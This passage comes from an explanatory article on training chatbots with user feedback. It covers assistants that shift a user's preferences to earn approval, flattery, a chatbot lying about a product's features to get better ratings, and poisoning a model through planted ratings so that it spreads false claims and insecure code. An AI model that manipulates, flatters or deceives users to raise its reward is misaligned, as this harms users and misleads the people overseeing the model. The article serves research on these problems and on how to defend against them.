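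The researchers give Bob a reward function R_θ, where θ stands for his current state of mind, and let the assistant's actions change θ. At first Bob rates each conspiracy theory at −100. Once he has been influenced, he rates it at 100. If doing nothing is worth 0, an assistant that shows him three in a row gets three different totals depending on whose ratings count:

- Bob as he was at the start: −100 − 100 − 100 = −300.
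- Bob as he is at each moment: −100 + 100 + 100 = 100.
- Bob as he is at the end: 100 + 100 + 100 = 300.

Judging the influence by Bob's final verdict makes it look best of all. Counting only his original preferences would protect him here, but it fails in other cases. If Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, the assistant would try to keep him one, even if he later began to have doubts. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate it if he becomes one. An assistant that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he is.

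Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for the assistant and find a problem with each.

| Whose preferences count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It can pay to change them early and collect approval later |
| The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person's at the start | The assistant resists later changes of mind, or pushes the poet into misery |
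| Those they would have had without the assistant | The assistant can't help them improve on these, and may still push the poet |
| The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | The assistant may be unable to do anything useful |
| The person's now, ignoring the future | Clickbait pays, because its later cost doesn't count |
| One "correct" version of the person | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it may still change the person |
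| Every version, none worse off than without the assistant | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Neither a short nor a long training horizon is safe in general. Training on an immediate thumbs-up comes closest to ignoring the future. This rules out influence that raises reward only after many conversations, and it can remove the incentive for slower kinds of influence. But it also misses long-term harm. A user may enjoy clickbait today and trust the service less next month, and only a longer horizon would count that loss. But Carroll and colleagues also prove, for a simple case with two states of mind, that if the person's average reward would be higher after moving from one state to the other, a long enough horizon always makes the influence worthwhile.

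A developer could instead penalise shifts in preferences, an approach that Carroll and other colleagues proposed for recommender systems in 2022. But it is hard to know how people would have changed without the chatbot. A strict penalty would also block influence that people want, such as a tutor getting a student interested in mathematics. Renaming Bob's two states "bored by maths" and "keen on maths" leaves the calculation the same, but most of us would then want the assistant to act, so a developer can't use the calculation alone to decide which changes are legitimate. The evidence for all these remedies consists of proofs and toy examples, so it shows how each can fail but not how often it would with real users.

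### Keeping user feedback out of the reward

A more cautious developer could use feedback only to find problems, and train the model on judgments from other people or from a language model. Paid annotators are harder to target, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its response, but Wen and colleagues found that they can still be misled.

Language models used as judges have their own biases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour flattery. They then trained a small Llama model with judges whose instructions either emphasised or played down those values. After 1,000 steps, the models trained with judges that emphasised the values agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often. This effect is modest given that the values were chosen for their likely influence,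 and values chosen at random moved the rate in both directions.

Excluding feedback from training also doesn't stop a model from adapting to the user during a conversation. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a description of the user directly before their question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. A developer who stores each user's preferences as text should therefore test whether the model still corrects mistakes after reading it.

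Feedback can also affect the model through decisions about what to release. If a company trains five candidate models without any thumbs data and releases the one with the most thumbs-ups, it is still selecting for whatever users reward, including flattery. Choosing among five models is much weaker optimisation than training on millions of ratings, but the same bias will recur with every release chosen this way.

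## Feedback from users who disagree or mean harm

Users want different things even when the chatbot doesn't influence them. If a developer fits one reward function to all their feedback, the training method determines how those preferences are combined, whether or not the developer has thought about it.

### What one reward for everyone measures

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the usual method does. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who gave it. They prove that with hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by *Borda count*, an old voting rule:

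Borda(a) = the share of people who prefer a to b, averaged over the other responses b.

In their motivating example, a college-admissions chatbot learns to leave out Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, because most of its users are well off and prefer other content. The table illustrates this with invented numbers, assuming that each student always picks the response worth more to them.

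| Response | Worth to better-off students (80%) | Worth to low-income students (20%) | Average benefit | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 3 | 2 | 2.8 | 0.90 |
| Interview tips | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.40 |
| Grant information | 1 | 20 | 4.8 | 0.20 |

Everyone prefers essay tips to interview tips, and 80% prefer essay tips to grant information, so essay tips have a Borda count of (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9. Grant information has the highest average benefit but gets the lowest reward.

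More comparisons wouldn't reveal the ranking by average benefit. If grant information were worth only 2.5 to low-income students, those students would make the same choices, but the average benefit of grant information would be 1.3, the lowest of the three. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover this ranking from comparisons alone. Borda count does recover it if the differences between people act like random noise of the same kind for every response.

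Borda count can also contradict majority rule. Suppose 55% of users prefer a short answer to a detailed one and a detailed one to a rambling one, while the other 45% prefer detailed, then rambling, then short. A majority prefers the short answer to either alternative, but the detailed answer wins with a Borda count of 0.73 to the short answer's 0.55. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the rule's known failures. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the rule as favouring broad acceptability over depth of support. The result also depends on which responses the developer includes. Without the rambling answer, the short one wins by 0.55 to 0.45, although nobody's preferences have changed.

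Maximizing average benefit would help the low-income students, but it isn't obviously the right goal. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to whoever feels most strongly can be dangerous.

### Learning a spread of rewards

Their remedy is to have the reward model estimate a distribution of rewards for each response. In one version, each response a has a mean μ(a) and a spread σ(a), and

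P(a over b) = Φ([μ(a) − μ(b)] / √[σ(a)² + σ(b)²]),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a given value. A second version estimates a probability for each of several evenly spaced rewards. In both, a wide distribution warns the developer that something missing from the data affects how people judge the response.

The researchers tested whether the method could detect mixed preferences, using a public Anthropic dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They removed the labels showing which criterion each annotator had used. The text of the responses explained 53% of the variation in reward in the mixed data, compared with 77% to 89% in either half alone, so the method detected the mixture.

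They then used *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. The second distributional version did this for 32% of them when it ranked responses by their average, but only 13% when it ranked them by the bottom 1% of their distributions. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The researchers didn't train a chatbot on any of these rewards.

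Such caution makes sense for harmful answers, but it wouldn't help the low-income students. In the table, grant information is worth 1 to the students who value it least, while essay tips are worth 2, so a cautious developer would still leave out the grants. The wide distribution is more useful as a reason to find out what divides the users. A chatbot that asks about income, or has a personalised reward model, can give each group what it needs.

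Later work collects more information from each person. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, for example, adds questions about whether a response is acceptable. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue for comparing three responses at a time instead of two.

A third option is to record how long people take to choose. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use a model from psychology in which evidence for one option or the other builds up until it reaches a threshold b. The stronger the preference v, the sooner this happens. With b = 1, people with preferences of 2.5 and 5 both pick their favourite more than 99% of the time, but the second group decides about twice as fast. The average preference is then

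average of v = average of z · w(t),

where z is +1 or −1 depending on the choice, t is the time taken, and w is a weight that is larger for quick choices. The researchers prove that this works even if each anonymous person makes only one choice and b is unknown, provided that everyone has the same b. It recovered the average in simulations and in an experiment on choices between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones. With chatbots, much of the response time is reading time, so a slow choice may just mean a long answer.

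*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) instead changes the goal, so that the policy gives each group's preferred answer in proportion to the group's estimated size. In the admissions example, this policy would give essay tips 80% of the time and grant information 20% of the time. The average benefit would rise from 2.8 to 3.2, but a low-income student would still have only a one-in-five chance of hearing about grants.

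### Who leaves feedback

All of these methods also need a representative sample of the public, and chatbot users aren't one. Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that 63% of American adults under 50 use chatbots, compared with about four in ten of those aged 50 to 64 and even fewer older people. A third of adults under 50 use them daily, which gives them more chances to leave feedback. The survey measured chatbot use, though, and far fewer people rate responses.

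Nam and colleagues counted ratings in about 120 of 6,300 conversations at Google, or 2%. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses thumbs ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, warns that raters are self-selected and may mostly rate responses that were notably good or bad. Liu and colleagues found that both praise and complaints in LMSYS-Chat-1M tended to follow less specific prompts.

The standard correction is to weight each group of conversations by its true share. Suppose half of all conversations are about coding, where 60% of responses are good, and half are about writing, where 90% are good. The true average is 75%. Suppose also that users rate 10% of coding responses and 2% of writing responses.

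| | Users rate regardless of satisfaction | Unhappy users rate four times as often |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up share, coding | 60% | 27% |
| Thumbs-up share, writing | 90% | 69% |
| All ratings pooled | 65% | 32% |
| Weighted by topic | 75% | 48% |

Weighting by topic corrects the first column completely but fails in the second, because there unhappy users are overrepresented within each topic, and changing the topic weights doesn't fix that.

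*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* reports the same pattern for simulated raters of real model responses. Weighting was off by 0.2 percentage points when the chance of a rating depended only on the topic, but by 25 points when unhappy users were up to ten times as likely to rate. The raw average was off by 36 points in the second case.

The paper's method adds rough assumptions about how often happy and unhappy users give ratings, which cut the second error to 8 points, but its 95% interval for the share of good responses still ran from 38% to 72%. When unhappy users were no more likely to rate, the assumptions made the estimate worse, with an error of 12.5 points. Ratings alone can't show whether unhappy users rate more often or are more numerous, so the developer still has to survey some users who gave no rating, although the paper argues that any operator can get the necessary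 figures from a feedback dashboard.

### Feedback meant to mislead

Some users give false feedback on purpose, and one person's ratings may affect the model even among thousands of honest ones. In experiments by Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (*LLM Hypnosis*, 2025), a user who could only write prompts and rate the responses changed what the model told everyone after its next round of training.

They simulated this with two open models of 7 billion parameters and report results mainly for one of them. The training set had 2,000 examples, 10% of them misleading. After training, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. In open-ended programming tasks, 60% of its solutions contained a security flaw that the misleading ratings had favoured. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who relied on such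 tests would have missed the problem.

Diluting the misleading feedback didn't remove the effect. With 100 misleading examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without them. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the misleading ratings all push the model in one direction, while ordinary feedback is mostly about other things, so it doesn't cancel them out.

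The effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. At the usual amounts of misleading feedback, its answers reverted to what it had learned earlier about the animal and the news. Even when half of 10,000 examples were misleading, only 16% of its answers repeated the false claim. The paper describes the results for another training method, DPO, as comparable, but its figures of 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended ones are much lower. The researchers didn't test a commercial chatbot, whose developer may filter feedback.

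They contacted major providers but tested no defences. Other researchers have designed training methods that tolerate a limited share of corrupted data. Some of these methods cover only reversed preferences, but a malicious user also chooses the prompts. A developer could also limit how much each account contributes, although this won't stop someone who has many accounts. Another option is to never learn factual claims from ratings, since the developer can check them against other sources.

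### Honest users with a reason to exaggerate

Users who mean no harm can also have a reason to give false feedback. In the earlier example, the 55% who want short answers get detailed ones because the detailed answer has the highest Borda count. If they all pretend to prefer the rambling answer to the detailed one, the detailed answer's count falls from 0.73 to 0.45, and the short answer wins with 0.55.

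A single user can skew the result, like the one in the earlier example who gave one star to pull a feature's average rating down towards four. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in the worst case, one strategic person can make the policy from an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. The proof uses someone who disagrees with everyone else and exaggerates a preference about something nobody cares about, including that person.

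A method is *strategy-proof* if nobody can do better by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with k people, any strategy-proof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible average benefit, however much data it has. For 100 people, that is 1%. The proof relies on a voting theorem, which says that a strategy-proof rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. Either kind of rule can produce very bad outcomes for everyone else.

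*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) takes *random dictatorship* as its main example of a strategy-proof rule. The developer picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's report matters only if they are picked, and in that case an honest report gets them what they want. In the admissions example, the average benefit would be 3.2, the same as with the proportional policy, compared with 4.8 for the best response.

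Kleine Buening and colleagues get around the worst case by adding assumptions. Their method estimates a separate reward function for each person, takes the median weight on each feature, and allows for uncertainty by choosing the policy with the best worst-case result. Medians resist exaggeration. In the star-rating example, the other four users gave five stars, so the median stays at five whether the last user gives four stars or one. What a person can gain by lying shrinks as the number of comparisons per person, n, grows, and the loss in average benefit is at most about

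√(d/k) + k · √(d/n),

where d is the number of features, leaving out constants and a factor for how well the data cover the possible responses.

The first term shrinks as more people take part, but the second grows. To keep the second term constant when the number of people doubles, the developer needs four times as many comparisons from each person. The developers at Google gave fewer than one rating each, on average, in nine weeks. The method also assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features and that a policy can adjust each feature independently, for example by making an answer shorter without making it less detailed.

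A median also ignores how strongly a minority feels. The median student in the admissions example is well off, so the grant information again ranks lower. Using a median to limit the influence of users who exaggerate a need therefore also reduces the influence of users who really have it.

### Consent and privacy

The data shared with each Claude rating analysed in *Who's in Charge?* include every earlier turn of the conversation, and Anthropic keeps them longer than ordinary conversations. A user who clicks a thumbs-up may think they are sharing only an opinion of one response, but they may also be sharing something harmful they wrote earlier, even if the message they rated is harmless.

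Those earlier messages can be very personal. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 American adults in June 2026, a third of chatbot users reported telling chatbots things they keep from other people. DuckDuckGo sells a private alternative, so it has an interest in that result.

Users can decline to rate a response, but they can't avoid giving implicit feedback, because anyone who uses a chatbot will rephrase, pause or leave. Echenique and colleagues recommend recording response times partly because this doesn't require identifying anyone, but few people would expect their hesitation to count as evidence of how strongly they feel. To get meaningful consent, a developer would have to explain which behaviour it records and what it infers, as well as whether it trains on conversations.

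An inferred preference can also reveal something the user never mentioned. Suppose 20% of students have low incomes, and 60% of them ask a follow-up question about grants, compared with 5% of better-off students. A student who asks that question then has a 75% probability of having a low income. Similarly, a preference for vegan recipes may suggest a religion or a medical condition, and repeated requests for reassurance may suggest anxiety.

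Training can encourage such inferences. Nam and colleagues built a summariser that describes users and is rewarded for helping to predict their choices, so if income predicts those choices, training rewards it for recording income. If the system stores the same information as a list of numbers instead of text, the user can't see what it has inferred.

Privacy also conflicts with the protections described above. To limit each account's influence or take a median across people, a developer has to know which ratings came from the same person. To check whether low-income students are underrepresented, it has to ask users about their income or guess it. One compromise is to link a person's ratings only until they have been combined into a single contribution, then delete the link. But the developer could no longer remove that contribution if the person withdrew their consent or turned out to be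 malicious.

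## Testing whether an update helped users

Different tests of whether a model update gave users better answers can produce opposite results. Researchers also disagree about whether the feedback in conversations is worth training on.

### The dispute over feedback in conversations

Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write two replacements for each response that a user had complained about. One took the complaint into account, and the other answered the original request from scratch. A reward model then compared the two. On prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, it preferred the replacement based on the complaint in 48% of cases when its input included the complaint, and in 19% when it didn't. On WildChat prompts, the figures were 44% and 9%.

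They also fine-tuned two models with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 replacements of each kind. GPT-4 scored their answers on MT-Bench and on 500 questions from WildBench, a benchmark of longer and harder requests from WildChat users. The table shows the scores after training on WildChat.

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
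| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Fresh answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Fresh answers to prompts that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers that used the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints gave the best scores on MT-Bench but did worse than fresh answers on WildBench, where Vicuna fell below its starting score. One explanation the researchers offer is that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow them less closely.

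In September 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied that the measurement was at fault. To be sure what was wrong with a response, they planted the errors themselves. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 model to 500 difficult questions, mostly about code and mathematics, and had Gemini 3 Flash make four faulty copies of each:

- One reversed a cause and its effect.
- One left out an essential detail, such as the condition that stops a database command from deleting every account.
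- One swapped a name, number or software library for a related but wrong one.
- One reversed a logical condition, such as "only if the user is an administrator".

Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the complaint a user might make. Two models then revised each faulty response, once with the complaint and once without it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked whether each revision fixed the problem. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 real complaints. The table shows how many problems each model resolved.

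| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large model (Gemini 3 Flash) | 86% | 96% |
| Planted errors, small model (Qwen3-8B) | 49% | 81% |
| Real complaints, large model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, small model | 26% | 53% |

Even a complaint that the answer was wrong, with no further detail, raised the share of planted errors resolved by about 3 percentage points for the large model and 10 for the small one.

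The researchers then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to pick the better revision. In the real cases where, according to the check, only the revision written with feedback had fixed the problem, Gemini preferred that revision 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. In the cases with planted errors, the figures were 55% and 81%.

When two answers differed only by a planted error, the judge chose the original over the faulty copy at least 96% of the time. It was less accurate when the texts also differed in other ways. Revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style, and the researchers conclude that the judge gave these too much weight. Accuracy was also lower on problems that a model couldn't fix unaided. As the judge, Gemini 3 Flash was right in 88% of cases where it could have fixed the error alone, and in 72% where it had needed the complaint.

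The check on real complaints is the weak point. Human annotators agreed with it well on planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly on 63 real cases (0.24). The check measures whether a revision addresses the complaint, and only one of the two revisions came from a model that was given the complaint. That revision may pass even if the complaint was mistaken.

An unreliable check also makes the judge look worse than it is. Suppose that, out of 100 cases, the revision with feedback is the only one to fix the problem in 15, both revisions fix it in 60, and neither does in 25. If the check is right 75% of the time for each revision, it will show about 24 cases in which only the feedback worked, but only about 8 of those will be real. In the other 16, the judge would have no reason to prefer the revision with feedback.

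The planted errors are therefore the better evidence. They show that a complaint can give a model information it would otherwise miss, and that an LLM judge can overlook a genuine correction. Unlike real users' complaints, however, the complaints about planted errors were always right.

Liu and colleagues' result on WildBench also stands. Models trained on answers that used the complaint scored lower on it than models trained on fresh answers, although they did best on MT-Bench. A biased judge may explain some of the lower WildBench scores, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't retrain any models to test this. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also kept only complaints that should apply to everyone, whereas Liu and colleagues used complaints of all kinds.

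Jin and colleagues, whose filtered rewrites did better with feedback than without, also ran a test that needs no judge. They trained a model using simulated users who only pointed out which step of a mathematical solution was wrong. The model's average accuracy on four sets of exam questions with known answers rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. They didn't compare this method with training on fresh solutions, so the test doesn't settle the dispute either.

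### What each test can miss

| Test | What the developer learns | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting held-out feedback | Whether the reward model predicts new reactions | Whether those reactions reflect what users want |
| LLM judge | Which response another model considers better | Corrections that the judge doesn't recognise |
| Simulated users | How the model copes with a whole conversation | Difficulties that only real people cause |
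| Live A/B test | How randomly chosen users react to each version | Harm that users don't notice during the test |
| Ratings after the consequences | Whether the advice worked out | Consequences that the user never learns about |

Predicting held-out feedback is the easiest test to run. The developer sets aside feedback from some users, ideally from a later period too, and checks whether the reward model predicts it. Accuracy is a poor measure for rare reactions. If one response in a thousand gets a heart, a model that never predicts a heart is right 99.9% of the time. A more useful measure is how often the model scores a response with a heart above one without. But good predictions don't guarantee a good reward. When Meta trained a chatbot using a network that predicted hearts well, the chatbot learned to say goodbye.

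### Bias in LLM judges

In early work on LLM judges, researchers worried that the judges favoured whichever response came first. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found almost none of this bias in five models but did find a strong preference for formatting. The test used 30 pairs of responses with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown with headings, bullet points and bold type. Four of the five judges chose the markdown version between 73% and 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average.

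*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier findings that fake references and rich formatting also sway human raters. A developer who replaces an LLM judge with hurried annotators may therefore keep part of the bias.

LLM judges are also poor at predicting what a particular person will like. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested four judges on predicting which parts of personalised research reports had satisfied real users. The judges had the same material as the users and six worked examples, but none did better than always giving the most common answer.

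Language models can do better when the question is less personal. *A/B Agent* (2026) used a language model to score proposed product strategies and compared the scores with the results of live tests. The overall score correlated with those results at 0.67, and the correctness score at 0.74.

A developer can reduce the judge's bias toward better-formatted responses by removing formatting before the comparison and asking a narrow question, such as whether the response now includes the missing step. The developer can also measure the bias by planting known errors in the better-formatted response and counting how many the judge misses. The judge should be a different model from the one that supplied the training reward, since the policy may have learned to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

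### How far simulated users differ from real ones

Developers can test a model in thousands of conversations with simulated users before any real person uses it. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) compared simulated users with people in nearly identical conversations and found similarities and significant differences. Larger studies have since measured how much those differences distort test results.

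In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, and gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. The customer-service agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% of people's messages were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. People also gave less information at a time and complained more openly.

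The researchers combined behaviour, task success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulator scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. A prompt that described the known differences lowered one simulator's overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

The benchmark's own measure of success, which checks the final state of a database, also differed from participants' judgments. Participants considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check successful. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the check misses what users care about. But the participants couldn't see the database, so some may have been satisfied when the task had actually failed, like the customers in Kongsilp's simulations.

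Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that changing only the user simulator moved an agent's success rate on shopping tasks from 67% to 76%. They also compared simulated users with people on 18 tasks, grouped by how often the agent had succeeded in five simulated runs. On the tasks where the agent had never succeeded in simulation, it succeeded with 31% of American participants. On those where it had succeeded in 60% of the runs, it succeeded only 39% of the time with people. Some of this gap is probably chance, because an agent that fails a task five times in a row will sometimes succeed on the sixth attempt.

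The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Success rates with simulated users differed from those with real users by an average of 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A developer who tests only with simulated users may therefore miss a fault that mostly affects one group.

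Tests with simulated users are least reliable when the model was also trained with those simulators. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, training an assistant with a language model playing the user raised its score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But in writing tasks, real participants chose its responses over the original model's only 50.6% of the time. People preferred a second assistant, trained with a simulator fitted to real users' messages, to the original 58.1% of the time.

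Testing the first assistant with the more realistic simulator would have helped only a little, because its score still rose from 60.9 to 72.9 although people saw no improvement. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many versions with simulators, then having people try a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

### Ratings once the consequences are known

Even real users may rate an answer wrongly if they can't yet tell how it will turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested whether ratings improve when people first see the consequences. Their method, *hindsight simulation*, works as follows:

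1. The chatbot gives advice, and a real or simulated user makes a decision.
2. A language model acts as a *world model* and simulates what happens next.
3. The evaluator sees the outcome and then rates the chatbot.
4. Ordinary RLHF or DPO trains the chatbot on these ratings.

As with the false flight confirmations, an immediate rating depends on the outcome that the user expects, so the chatbot can raise it by changing what the user believes. In hindsight simulation, the probability of each outcome comes from the world model, which doesn't see the chatbot's answer:

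hindsight value = Σ P(outcome | the world model) · value of the outcome.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Buying a suitable one is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. The chatbot falsely says that a certain television has 8K, which leaves the customer 90% sure it is suitable, so the expected value of buying it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the world model gives the television a 20% chance of being suitable, the hindsight value is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. An honest answer leads to no purchase and scores 0, so the lie gets a higher immediate rating than the honest answer but a lower hindsight rating. A more persuasive lie wouldn't change the world model's estimate. But if the world model wrongly estimated the chance at 60%, the lie would score 0.2 in hindsight, still higher than the honest answer.

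The researchers trained small Llama models to advise on shopping, restaurants and university courses. The chatbot could see a table of each option's features, while the simulated user had to ask about them. As training on immediate ratings went on, the user's satisfaction rose but the real value of the user's choices fell, whereas training with hindsight simulation raised both.

They then ran the shopping test with 200 people, who rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

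| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the first rating would have found no difference between the two chatbots. But the researchers assigned the participants' requirements, and a single fact decided whether a purchase was good. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that one simulated outcome may not be enough when advice has complex, long-term effects. In those cases, a developer can ask real users again later, although many won't reply.

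### How many messages an A/B test needs

In an A/B test, the developer assigns users at random to the old or the new version and compares their reactions. Suppose 0.1% of messages get a heart, and the developer wants to detect a 10% relative rise, to 0.11%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real rise (80% *power*) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number of messages needed in each group is then

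n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.0011. The first factor is 7.84, the bracket is about 0.0021, and the square of the difference is 0.00000001. The answer is about 1.65 million messages per group, which would produce roughly 1,650 hearts in one group and 1,810 in the other.

| Starting rate | Relative change to detect | Messages per group |
|---|---|---|
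| 0.1% | 30% | 200,000 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1.65 million |
| 0.1% | 1% | 160 million |
| 7% | 10% | 22,000 |

The rate in the last row is roughly how often Nam and colleagues' labeller found negative messages at Google. A developer with few users may have to rely on common signals like these, even if they are harder to interpret.

These figures hold only if every message is independent, but some people send hearts often and others never do. If each user sends m messages and the correlation between any two of a user's reactions is ρ, the developer must multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 messages per user and ρ = 0.05, the factor is 1.95, and each group needs about 3.2 million messages from 160,000 users.

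Real improvements can be much smaller than 10%. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes how a streaming service tested written explanations of its recommendations on tens of millions of members over five weeks. The explanations had already met the standards of the service's LLM judge. They raised the share of sessions in which people found something to watch by 0.3%, a change few developers could detect.

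### A test plan for one update

Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot on complaints in follow-up messages, and 7% of responses currently lead to a complaint.

1. *Fix the measures and the end date before the test.* The main measure might be the complaint rate, with a target of 6.3%. Someone who tracks 20 independent measures has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if the update changes nothing. Checking the results every day and stopping at the first good one also produces false alarms.

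2. *Add a measure that played no part in training.* Reviewers could read a random sample of conversations, including the tool calls and the users who never reacted, and judge whether the chatbot completed the request. They shouldn't know which version they are reading. If about 75% of requests succeed, 3,600 conversations per group are enough that chance alone would produce a fall of two percentage points only about one time in 40. OpenAI's live test of GPT-4o lacked such a measure, since flattery could improve everything it tracked.

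3. *Test the model before any user sees it.* This should include planted errors, false claims that the user wants confirmed, and conversations like those in the training data. Several simulators can screen for obvious failures, and a small group of people can repeat some of the tasks.

4. *Hold back a group of users.* The developer assigns people, not messages, at random and keeps perhaps 5% on the old version for three months. If further updates follow, comparing everyone else with this group shows their combined effect, which tests of single updates can miss.

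5. *Ask again later.* Two weeks after a conversation, the developer asks a random sample from both groups whether the booking was real, the code still works or the advice was right.

6. *Decide in advance when to reverse the update.* The developer could restore the old version if completed requests fall by more than two points, if the model confirms more false claims, or if later ratings fall while immediate ones rise. One confirmed case of serious harm should pause the release for investigation. These conditions should apply even if complaints fall and users say they like the new version.

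The developer has to keep the old version ready for use throughout the test, and should also keep feedback on the new version out of training until the test ends. Otherwise, an update that was reversed could still influence the next model through that feedback.
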